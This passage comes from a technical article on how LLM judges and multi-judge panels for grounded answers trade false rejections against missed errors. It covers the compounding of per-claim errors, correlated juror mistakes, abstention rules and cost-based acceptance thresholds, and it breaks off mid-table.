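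The answer-level judge looks much better if half of the 200 bad answers have an omission and the other half an invented claim. The evidence and adequacy judges then accept 42 of the bad answers instead of 10, and the answer-level judge reduces that to about 6. It still rejects 105 extra good answers, but it catches 36 bad ones, so it rejects about three good answers for each bad one it catches, down from 12.

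The lower estimate of rejected good answers depends on the answer-level judge catching 85% of omissions, which is optimistic. When Fox and colleagues asked a simple yes-or-no judge about support and completeness together, it flagged about 40% of the medical notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. At those rates, a judge would catch about 10 of the 24 omissions that the other judges missed and reject 222 of the 699 good answers they passed.

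### Why long answers fail more often

The evidence judge's 5% in the example is a rate for whole answers, but such a judge works claim by claim. If it passes each supported claim 95% of the time, and one failed claim fails the answer, the chance that a fully supported answer passes is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every claim:

| Claims in the answer | Chance that a fully supported answer passes |
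|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

This again assumes independent errors. Without that assumption, between 50% and 95% of the ten-claim answers would pass. With independent errors, the judge would have to pass 99.5% of supported claims to pass 95% of these answers.

Longer answers also make the judge look better at catching bad answers than it is. If an answer has nine supported claims and one invented claim, and the judge accepts the invented claim 20% of the time, the whole answer passes only 13% of the time. In another 7% of cases, the judge misses the invented claim but fails the answer because it wrongly rejects a supported one. A results table would show these cases as correct rejections.

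The same arithmetic applies to a whole test set. In the system that Zeloni and colleagues describe, a single blocked answer stops the release. If a check wrongly blocked one good answer in a thousand, it would stop 26% of flawless versions when each was tested on 300 answers. Zeloni and colleagues reserve blocking for critical violations, such as leaks of personal data.

Jacovi and colleagues provide some evidence on length, and it goes against the idea that reading an answer as a whole makes a judge harsh. They tried several prompts on responses that people had labeled. One prompt asked for a single verdict on the response. Another made the judge label every sentence, and a third added a double check to the sentence labels. Each cell gives the share of grounded responses rejected, then the share of ungrounded responses accepted:

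| Judge | One verdict on the response | Sentence by sentence | Sentence by sentence, double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% / 73% | 35% / 34% | 49% / 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% / 95% | 5% / 56% | 21% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 1% / 94% | 17% / 32% | 39% / 18% |

All three models rejected the fewest good responses when they gave a single verdict, but they also accepted most of the bad ones. The sentence-by-sentence prompt also told the judge to be "very strict", so length explains only part of the difference. Adding an answer-level judge leads to more rejected good answers because each answer must pass another check, and often because the judge's instructions set a higher standard. Reading the whole answer at once does not in itself make a judge conservative.

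Ji built a more extreme test by joining claims from WiCE, a dataset that pairs statements from Wikipedia with evidence. Each new item combined four claims and counted as grounded only if the evidence supported all four. The table compares a single judge running on GPT-5 mini with a panel of three running on GPT-5.5 Chat. The predicted figures are the single-claim rates raised to the fourth power:

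| | Single judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Supported single claims recognized | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Predicted for four supported claims | 59% | 40% |
| Four supported claims recognized | 0.2% | 3.8% |

The length effect explains only part of this collapse. Both systems recognized about 97% of the unsupported combinations, but their overall accuracy was 48.5% and 50.5%, about the 50% they would have scored by rejecting every item. They were therefore rejecting nearly everything. The skeptic's veto did not cause the collapse, because the three judges made almost identical errors on this set, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98.

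The judges may have required more explicit proof for long statements than for short ones. Ji also derived the labels from the four parts instead of having people read the combined item, which may have contributed. Some of the misses may be abstentions, which Ji counted as wrong. The two systems ran on different models, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about panels.

### Mistakes and stricter standards

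A judge can reject a good answer for two reasons. It may make a mistake, such as missing the sentence that gives the 14-day limit. Or it may process the text correctly but apply a stricter standard than the developer chose. For example, it may reject "Yes, you can return it within 14 days" for leaving out the fee, even though the answer is good under the developer's tolerant rule.

Under the tolerant rule, rejecting a good answer counts as a false rejection whether the judge made a mistake or correctly followed strict instructions, but the two cases need different remedies. In the invented example, the answer-level judge rejects 120 of the 800 good answers. Suppose 80 of the 120 leave out a detail, and the developer is willing to tolerate the omission. A more accurate judge with the same instructions could accept at most the other 40. To get the 80 accepted, the developer would have to change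 the instructions.

Answer-level judges are prone to the second kind of rejection because their prompts tend to combine several conditions, as the prompt for von Däniken and colleagues' task judge does. When that judge rejected a correct HotpotQA answer, it returned only "no", which did not show whether it had misread the answer or required more from it.

A change of prompt shows how far instructions alone can move these rates. For the second version of FACTS Grounding, the maintainers of *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested their original judge prompt and a slightly modified one on the same 320 responses. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

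| Judge and prompt | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) | Ungrounded responses accepted (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5, modified | 69 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | 19 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, modified | 42 | 37 |

With the modified prompt, GPT-5 rejected 51 more good responses and caught 27 more bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 23 more good ones and caught only 8 more bad ones. The maintainers chose GPT-5 with the modified prompt as one of their two judges, accepting a 27% false rejection rate in exchange for better detection of ungrounded responses.

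### A final check that withholds verdicts

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, recorded a system's verdicts before and after its final check, which makes it possible to count what the check cost. The system verifies claims instead of answering questions. A small Qwen model reads a claim with up to eight passages and decides whether they support it, refute it, conflict or do not contain enough information. Four rules then apply, and a verdict that fails any of them becomes "not enough information":

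- Stance alignment: a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked the same way with reasonable confidence.
- Coverage: for "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Conflict declaration: the judge must choose "conflicting evidence" when it has marked passages on both sides, and only then.
- Attribution review: if the claim appears to report what somebody said, a second model call checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

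The main test covered 293 claims, with the annotators' own evidence in a small store so that the search could hardly miss it. The coverage rule never came into play. The other three withheld 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts withheld | Were right | Were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 14 |

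"Not enough information" was the correct label for only five of the 14 wrong verdicts, so the number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. A company that would rather admit ignorance than mislead a customer might still accept this. But the attribution review was a bad trade, since it withheld seven correct verdicts to stop three wrong ones. It is also the only rule that calls a model a second time, so it most resembles an additional judge.

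One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" as of March 11, 2020. A passage reported no confirmed cases there on that date, and the judge correctly refuted the claim. But the word "declared" triggered the attribution review, which withheld the verdict. Another review began because the program mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a reporting verb.

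All of the net loss was on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the other two sets, which draw on Wikipedia, the rules added one correct verdict overall. The loss on AVeriTeC was between six and nine verdicts in all 13 comparable versions of the system. The team had used the claims during development, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims.

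Pavlíček and colleagues also traced the unnecessary abstentions. Thirty-four claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted ended up as "not enough information", and for 33 of them the judge had all the annotated evidence. The rules overturned a verdict on 18 of those 33, and the judge itself abstained on the other 15.

In five of the 18 cases, the judge made a mistake filling out the form. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the passage refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The stance rule detected the mismatch but could only abstain. A rule that derived the verdict from the judge's markings would have been right in all five cases.

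The judge's 15 abstentions look more like the result of a stricter standard. The annotators accepted a passage that calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The judge did not, which is reasonable because a film can be both. For four other claims, the evidence traced the story to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators marked these claims as refuted, but the judge found no information in the passages about the event itself. Anthropic's Claude proposed these explanations from the saved records, and Pavlíček and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

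The number of correct verdicts lost to the rules also depended on the model. In a separate test, ten judges read identical passages under the same rules, without the attribution review. The rules' effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. The model that lost fifteen often returned "supported" but reported too little coverage, so the coverage rule overturned those verdicts. Across all ten models, the rules withheld 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones.

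### Disqualifying unresponsive answers

FACTS Grounding applies this check after the grounding check, and Jacovi and colleagues found that adding it lowered scores by 1% to 5%. In the published averages across judges and test sets, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell the most, by 2.9 points (from 85.8 to 82.9), and OpenAI's o1-preview fell the least, by 0.4 points. The December 2025 version keeps the check but reports only the final scores.

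These reductions include many responses that were rightly disqualified, so they are not false rejection rates. They are also small partly because a response stays in if any one of the three judges considers it responsive ("any may pass"). On 450 labeled responses, the judges individually disqualified 5%, 12% and 16% of the responsive ones and missed 63% to 81% of the unresponsive ones. Because all three must agree to disqualify a response, the panel rejects at most 5% of responsive ones, but it also catches at most 19% of unresponsive ones. If one objection had been enough, the panel would have rejected between 16% and 34% of responsive ones.

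### What happens when developers remove a check

Running a panel with and without its answer-level judge on the same grounded answers would directly measure how many more good answers the panel rejects because of that judge. No published study appears to have done this, so the number has to be inferred from the arithmetic and from related experiments. Zhang's comparison can't provide it, because its fully supported answers were word-for-word copies of the reference and every design accepted at least 94% of them.

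Some researchers have removed a comparable check from other kinds of system. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports that removing a critic raised recall by 1.6 points and lowered precision by 3.0, so the critic had been discarding some correct results along with the wrong ones. In *FactReview* (2026), which checks the claims in research papers, removing the check on experimental design raised coverage to 80.2% but also raised false support from 6.8% to 12.7%.

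Of these systems, the one most like a shop's assistant answers staff questions at a scientific facility. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate rose from 7.7% to 11.4% when the developers removed the system's self-critique step. Coverage of the vital facts rose by only 0.4 points, which only weakly suggests that the step had removed little good content, because the test had just 19 questions and the true change could plausibly have been 15 points in either direction. The step also removes weak claims rather than rejecting the whole answer, so its mistakes do less damage than an answer-level judge's would.

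*Theoria* (2026) compares a verifier that checks reasoning step by step with a judge that gives one overall verdict. The judge was again more lenient, accepting 52 answers that the verifier did not certify. Of these, 42 were correct and ten were wrong.

A rejection does much less harm if the system can try again. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) built a research system in which a verifier checks each intermediate finding and sends rejected ones back with feedback. Removing the verifier and the citation checks lowered accuracy on one set of 150 questions from 73.3% to 57.3%. Keeping them required more computation, because the median amount of text the models had to read per question more than doubled.

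The records of that system contain signs of both kinds of rejection. The verifier approved 101 proposals after rejecting an earlier attempt. Forty of them contained a new answer. Another 37 kept an earlier answer but changed the sources, so the verifier had probably rejected the proof rather than the answer. In the remaining 24, neither the answer nor the set of sources was new, which suggests that the verifier was inconsistent. Accuracy rose from 67.3% when one retry was allowed to 73.3% with five, then fell to 66.0% with ten.

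## Do several judges do better than one?

A panel with divided scopes needs more calls than a single judge and can reject more good answers, so it is worth running only if it makes better decisions. A developer can test this by running the panel and a single-judge baseline on the same answers. Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of adding judges, because they usually change something else too.

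### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the shop wants to compare one judge with a panel made up of an evidence judge and an adequacy judge. A fair test has seven requirements:

- Both arms use the same model and the same evidence. Otherwise a better model or an extra passage could explain the whole difference.
- The single judge gets the panel's full instructions, including the list of required points. A panel that beats a judge with the prompt "Is this answer good?" may owe its lead to clearer instructions.
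- Both arms cost the same, or the results state what each one cost. For the price of a second call, the single judge could reason for longer or check its own verdict.
- The results give recall for good and bad answers separately, because a panel can become more accurate on a particular test set just by becoming stricter or more lenient.
- The statistical test is paired, meaning that it compares the two arms answer by answer.
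- The mix of good and bad answers resembles what the system produces in use.
- The labels come from people, or from faults that the researchers planted, and not from the judges themselves.

In an invented example of a paired test on 400 answers, the panel is right on 30 that the single judge gets wrong, and the single judge is right on 18 that the panel gets wrong. The panel is therefore 3 percentage points more accurate, but only those 48 answers distinguish the two. If the panel and the single judge were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Calculating that probability requires the two disagreement counts, which can't be recovered from the accuracy figures alone.

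None of the studies below meets all seven requirements, and in most of them the judges share a single task. Only *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives each judge a different quality to check, but it reports no single-judge baseline.

### Planting a single fault

Good labels are hard to get, because people disagree about partial support. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided much of this problem by planting one known fault in the evidence:

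1. A model picks a claim on which the answer to a question depends. One question was how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the top women's league in the US. The claim was that attendance had risen by 48%.
2. The model rewrites every passage that states the claim, so that they all give the same false value, 35%.
3. Automated checks confirm that the altered passages are consistent and no longer reveal the original value. Of 300 questions, 275 passed.
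4. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answer the question from the altered passages.
5. The same three models judge every answer against the original passages, without knowing what changed.

An answer that gives the figure as 35% is faithful to the passages its model received but contradicts the ones the judge receives, and the researchers know exactly where the contradiction is. For the laptop question, they could change "14 days" to "30 days" in the assistant's copy of the policy and give the judge the real policy.

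About half of the answers repeated only the false value. The judges caught the error in 85% of their verdicts on these answers, but in only 67% of their verdicts on answers that gave both the false value and the original. When they flagged an error, they pointed to an altered passage at least 94% of the time.

Selvam and Ghosh tested whether models judge their own answers more leniently. They compared the judges on the same answer, because the three models behaved differently and comparing average scores would have been misleading. Grok refused or called the evidence insufficient on 25% of the questions, and GPT did so on 5%. The comparison showed no clear sign of favoritism. A judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely than the other two to catch the planted error in its own model's answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely.

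Another problem was that the labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, while the judges were asked to flag any factual error. Measured against the labels, 209 verdicts were false alarms. A person reviewed 25 of these and found that 22 had correctly flagged some other error, two came from mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim but credited the US financial regulator with an accounting rule that another body had issued. A panel comparison could go wrong in the same way if its labels covered only whether the sources supported an answer, while one of its judges also checked completeness.

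A developer could extend the method to omissions by deleting the fee from the assistant's copy of the policy, then checking whether an adequacy judge with the full policy flags the missing fee. Answers written from the unaltered policy would show how often each arm rejects good answers. Selvam and Ghosh ran neither test. They also compared individual judges without combining their verdicts, so their results don't show whether a panel would do better.

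### Juries with a shared task

The idea of replacing one judge with a jury became popular through the work of Verga and colleagues, who had three small models vote on whether an answer contained the reference answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with human labels on three sets of questions:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
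| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Jury of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but much of its lead came from the choice of baseline. Each of its members also beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Compared with its best member, the jury's kappa was 0.014 higher on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, but 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. GPT-4's prompt also suited it poorly, and adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. These models are now very old, but the experiment shows why a single-judge baseline needs a good prompt.

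*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared a larger jury with its best member. In the first three tests below, the judges decide how one short text relates to another, and the label is the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, they decide which of two responses is better.

| Test | Jury of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
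| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the jury every time, but a developer needs labeled data to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the jury scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average. A jury can therefore be a sensible choice, but only for a developer who has no labels.

The jury gained so little because its members tended to make the same mistakes. The study measures this with the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The number of effective votes is then:

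effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, made the jury 1.3 points more accurate.

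Weighted voting did not help much either. Even when the weights came from the correct labels, the most stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

A jury can outperform a single judge even when its members' errors overlap, though the overlap limits the gain. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labeling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the jury outperformed each of its members. Model family did matter here. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) adds that a judge with poor overall reliability can still be useful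 on one type of item, while a reliable judge can be redundant.

Juries may also be slightly more consistent than single judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges contradicted themselves when comparing pairs of answers. On the easier questions, a jury of three strong models gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.7% of pairs, compared with 7.2% for its best member. For a jury of weaker models, the figures were 11.6% and 13.3%. Debates between copies of one model mostly increased inconsistency. With a small Qwen model, it rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier questions and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. With a larger Qwen model, it also rose on the easier questions but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on the harder ones.

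The members of each of these juries answered the same question about the same material. The formula for effective votes needs some care when judges have different scopes. An evidence judge that passes the answer with the missing fee has made no error, so each judge's errors should be counted against labels for its own question. If the shop counted both judges' errors against a single overall label, it would measure the difference between their tasks as well as their mistakes.

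### A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Ji tested a panel that comes closer to a division of labor. Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, received the same claim and evidence but different instructions:

- The skeptic looks for contradictions, unsupported parts and incomplete evidence.
- The advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejects a claim mainly when the evidence clearly contradicts it or is missing.
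- The domain expert checks that the evidence covers the names, quantities, relationships and separate parts of the claim.

The three judges differ more in their standards than in their scope. All three decide whether the same evidence supports the same claim, but the skeptic leans toward a strict rule and the advocate toward a tolerant one. The domain expert checks whether the evidence covers the claim. No judge on the panel checks adequacy, meaning whether an answer covers the question.

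Each judge gives a verdict, a confidence rating and its reasons. It then reads the others' arguments and may change its verdict, so every claim takes six calls. A program combines the final verdicts by going through these rules in order:

1. Return an early verdict if the case meets certain structural conditions.
2. If at least two judges say "grounded", return "grounded".
3. If at least two say "not grounded", return "not grounded".
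4. If nobody could judge the input, mark it as unjudgeable.
5. If the vote is split and the skeptic objects, return "not grounded".
6. Otherwise, abstain.

The test used 1,950 examples, half of them grounded, from six datasets and ran each example six times to cover every speaking order. Abstentions counted as errors. The single-judge baseline ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini.

The table leaves out the set of four-claim combinations, on which both systems rejected nearly everything. The three columns after the accuracies show the panel's change from the baseline in percentage points. The last column shows what the change in accuracy would be if 90% of the answers were grounded and recall for each class stayed the same.

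| Dataset | Single judge | Panel | Accuracy | Recall, grounded | Recall, not grounded | Accuracy if 90% grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 | +16.1 |
| RAGTruth (RAG output) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 | −5.0 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 | −6.8 |
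| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 | −6.6 |

Of these five differences in accuracy, only the gain on VitaminC and the loss on SciFact were clearly larger than chance would produce. On every set except SciFact, recall rose for one class and fell for the other, which suggests that the panel was mostly stricter or more lenient than the baseline rather than better at telling good claims from bad.

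On RAGTruth, the set most like a shop's assistant, the panel was 2 points more accurate than the single judge on a balanced test. But it failed to recognize 23% of grounded examples, compared with 16% for the single judge, so it would be about 5 points less accurate in a system whose answers are usually grounded.

None of these differences can be credited to the panel, because the two arms ran on different models. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation and reports what happened with a reasoning model as the baseline:

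| Dataset | Panel minus GPT-5 mini | Panel minus reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +8.5 | −1.3 |
| RAGTruth | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| WiCE | −2.0 | −2.3 |

Two of the three differences changed sign. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the panel's score changed as well as the baseline. The reasoning model scored 73.4% on WiCE, so a difference of −2.3 points puts the panel at about 71%, compared with 80.9% in the main test.

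### What the discussion added

Ji also examined the panel's discussion while keeping the model the same. The judges' second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round. The median difference between a new argument and the earlier ones was 0.068, on a measure where 0 means no difference. The discussion still had some effect, since the panel's accuracy on WiCE was 83.6% when the judges had the full record of the previous round and 78.8% when they did not. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on speaking order. Panels rejected more claims when the skeptic spoke first and accepted more when the advocate did.

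The judges' errors were correlated, so the three roles did not give the panel three independent opinions. Across all the sets, the correlation was 0.858 between the advocate and the domain expert, 0.645 between the skeptic and the domain expert, and 0.516 between the skeptic and the advocate. By the formula for effective votes, the panel had about 1.3 votes, although the formula works best when the correlations are similar.

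The skeptic was most independent on WiCE, where the correlation between its errors and the advocate's was only 0.288. But the errors of the advocate and the domain expert had a correlation of 0.927 there, and the skeptic's veto could not overrule those two when they made the same mistake.

Ji then tried to improve the panel by having a model rewrite its instructions. The panel judged 120 new examples with the original instructions and with each of seven rewrites. It was right on 53.3% with the original, far below its average in the main test, and on 59.2% with the best rewrite. With the original instructions, it had abstained on all seven examples that the best rewrite fixed. That rewrite told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and inferences, and to call a claim "not grounded" when support was missing instead of abstaining. A second test showed a gain of 5 points, but the gain in the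 first test could be due to chance after correction for trying seven versions.

Every version got the same 49 of the 120 examples wrong. In 40 of those, the panel rejected a grounded claim. Half of the 120 examples were grounded, so the panel rejected the same two-thirds of the grounded claims whatever its instructions. Adding another judge with a veto could only make these false rejections more common.

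Different models can share this tendency too. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, ten judges read identical passages and together abstained 476 times on claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The system's rules caused 85 of these abstentions and the judges caused the other 391, often on the same claims. Some abstentions may have been correct because the passage lacked enough evidence. But if ten models abstain on the same claim after reading the same passage, adding an eleventh is unlikely to help.

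Ji suggests giving the judges different evidence or tools, though the study did not test this. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that can use tools, plan or work together, compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, so these abilities do not guarantee an improvement.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

A developer might accept an answer when all the judges agree and look more closely only when they disagree. *JuryProbe* tested how risky this is. Three small judges checked true claims from FEVER and copies in which the researchers had changed a number or a name. The judges first received each claim without any reference.

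One analysis covered only the false claims that a stronger model could detect. When a claim had an altered number, all three judges accepted it 15.9% of the time, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For altered names, the rate was 3.1%, 18 times the expected rate. When the same judges received a trusted reference, no false claim was accepted by all three.

The next table compares several ways of using the reference for claims about numbers. "Accepted" means at least two of the three judges accepted the claim, except in the second row, where all three must accept it unless they have the reference.

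| When the judges get the reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Only when they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Only when a majority accepts the claim | 0% | 58.1% |
| Always | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on missed every false claim that all three had accepted. When only accepted claims were checked, all the false ones were caught, but true claims that the judges had already rejected could not be recovered.

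These results are a best case, because the altered claims were small edits of facts in the reference. On SciFact, where the claims were not written to match the reference, all three judges accepted the same ten of 190 false claims when they had no evidence. With evidence, they never all accepted the same false claim, though their errors were still correlated, less strongly than before. Three larger judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, all accepted the same 21 of the 190 false claims without evidence.

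When a simple search engine supplied up to three sentences for each claim the judges had accepted, the share of false SciFact claims accepted fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%. The search had often missed the sentence that supported a claim, so rejecting the claim was reasonable given the evidence supplied.

A reference can make a panel worse. One set contained 300 claims that contradicted themselves, which the judges could detect without evidence. They accepted 4 of these when they saw only the claim and 42 when they also saw a reference. The reference may have distracted them from the contradiction. Adding a judge that reads the answer without the evidence could help a panel catch such contradictions.

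JuryProbe concerns judges that all have the same task. Its warning applies most directly to judges that fall back on their own knowledge, whereas grounded answers normally come with evidence. But Ji's judges shared many errors even though they all had the evidence.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Judges can also agree because they share a standard that people do not. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between scores:

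| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can verify. Averaging more judges' scores moved the result toward the judges' shared view rather than the human one. When a panel checks grounded answers, this risk is probably greatest for partial support. Even if every judge would fail an answer for a missing fee, the shop's customers may disagree.

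Judges and people also need to be compared against the same target. When Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two, the judges on average did worse than the person. On task quality, a judge's correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.519, which is higher than the 0.474 between two people. That gap doesn't show that judges do better, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores, since individual quirks partly cancel out.

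He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a similar method to judges of software documentation and code. The best judges from three earlier studies agreed with the other raters less than a held-out person did. Two methods that combine several judging agents did not consistently improve on those judges, and neither did three newer models. The researchers also found that selecting the items on which people disagree can create a false advantage for a judge, because the selection lowers the measured agreement between people but does not use the judge's scores. When they put a human rater in the judge's place, that rater could show the same advantage.

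### Judges that check different qualities

Seo and colleagues used a panel of judges with different questions to check test data rather than answers. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each statement came with a document and a human label for whether the document supported it. They suspected that some labels were wrong and wanted to find them without rereading everything.

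Four models first checked each statement and explained their verdicts. On about 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three judges, all running on GPT-4o mini, then assessed the models' explanations:

- The completeness judge decided whether the explanation had checked every important part of the statement.
- The coherence judge decided whether the reasoning led to the verdict.
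- The faithfulness judge decided whether each step of the reasoning was justified.

An explanation can pass on one of the questions and fail on another. For the answer "You can return it within 14 days for a 15% fee", an explanation that checks only the 14-day limit could be coherent and faithful but incomplete. It could also be complete but incoherent if it checks both the limit and the fee and then reaches the wrong verdict.

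A disputed label went to people only if all three judges approved the explanation that contradicted it. This left 344 statements, which two annotators each reviewed:

| What the annotators found | Statements |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 |
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

So about 80% of the statements that reached the annotators had a real problem with the label. The "all must pass" rule suits this purpose because a false alarm takes up several minutes of an annotator's time. But nobody reviewed the disputed labels that the judges filtered out, so we don't know how many problems the judges missed. Seo and colleagues argue that a single score cannot capture the different ways in which reasoning can fail, but they did not test whether one judge with all three questions would have selected the same statements. The annotators also read a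 model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them.

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth after Seo and colleagues fixed wrong labels and removed ambiguous statements. The ranking excluded the four models that had helped find these problems. Two of the strongest remaining models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear statements but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

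Many of the ambiguous statements resemble the borderline cases of partial support. Some depended on an inference, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Others depended on whether a rounded number was close enough, or involved a document that gave only part of a name.

The labels on such statements can easily distort a comparison between a panel and a single judge. The 14 benchmarks included RAGTruth, WiCE and SciFact, which Ji also used. Even after removing statements that a model considered unverifiable, Seo and colleagues found 7 ambiguous cases among 100 from RAGTruth, 10 among 100 from WiCE and 1 among 90 from SciFact. Ji's panel and baseline differed by only 2 points on RAGTruth and WiCE, so how annotators labeled the ambiguous cases could have determined which scored higher.

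## When should a partially supported answer be accepted?

Whether to accept a borderline answer depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, so even a perfectly accurate panel can't settle it. A shop that sends out a slightly wrong answer may have to refund a fee, while a slightly wrong dose from a hospital may injure a patient.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an answer meets the chosen standard. Let c_A be the cost of accepting an answer that fails the standard and c_R the cost of rejecting one that meets it. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

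accepting: (1 − p) × c_A

rejecting: p × c_R

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_A is less than p × c_R. Adding p × c_A to both sides and dividing by c_A + c_R gives the rule:

accept when p > c_A / (c_A + c_R)

The threshold depends only on how much more harmful it is to accept a bad answer than to reject a good one. If it is twice as harmful in the shop, the threshold is 2/3, or about .67. If it is 50 times as harmful for a drug dose question in the hospital, the threshold is 50/51, or about .98. An answer with a 90% chance of being good should therefore be accepted in the shop and rejected in the hospital. If rejecting a good answer counts as 1 unit of harm, rejecting this answer causes 0.9 units on average in either place, while accepting it causes 0.2 in the shop and 5 in the hospital.

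*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces a medical version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1980 set the threshold for treating a patient at harm / (harm + benefit).

The formula requires a partially supported answer to count as either good or bad, but it doesn't determine which. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being complete and fully supported, a 35% chance of being partially supported and a 5% chance of being wrong. If partial support counts as bad, p is 0.60 and the shop rejects the answer. If it counts as good, p rises to 0.95 and the shop accepts it.

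A developer can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by giving partial support its own costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Here it is with invented costs:

| State of the answer | Probability | Shop accepts | Shop rejects | Hospital accepts | Hospital rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
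| Complete and supported | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
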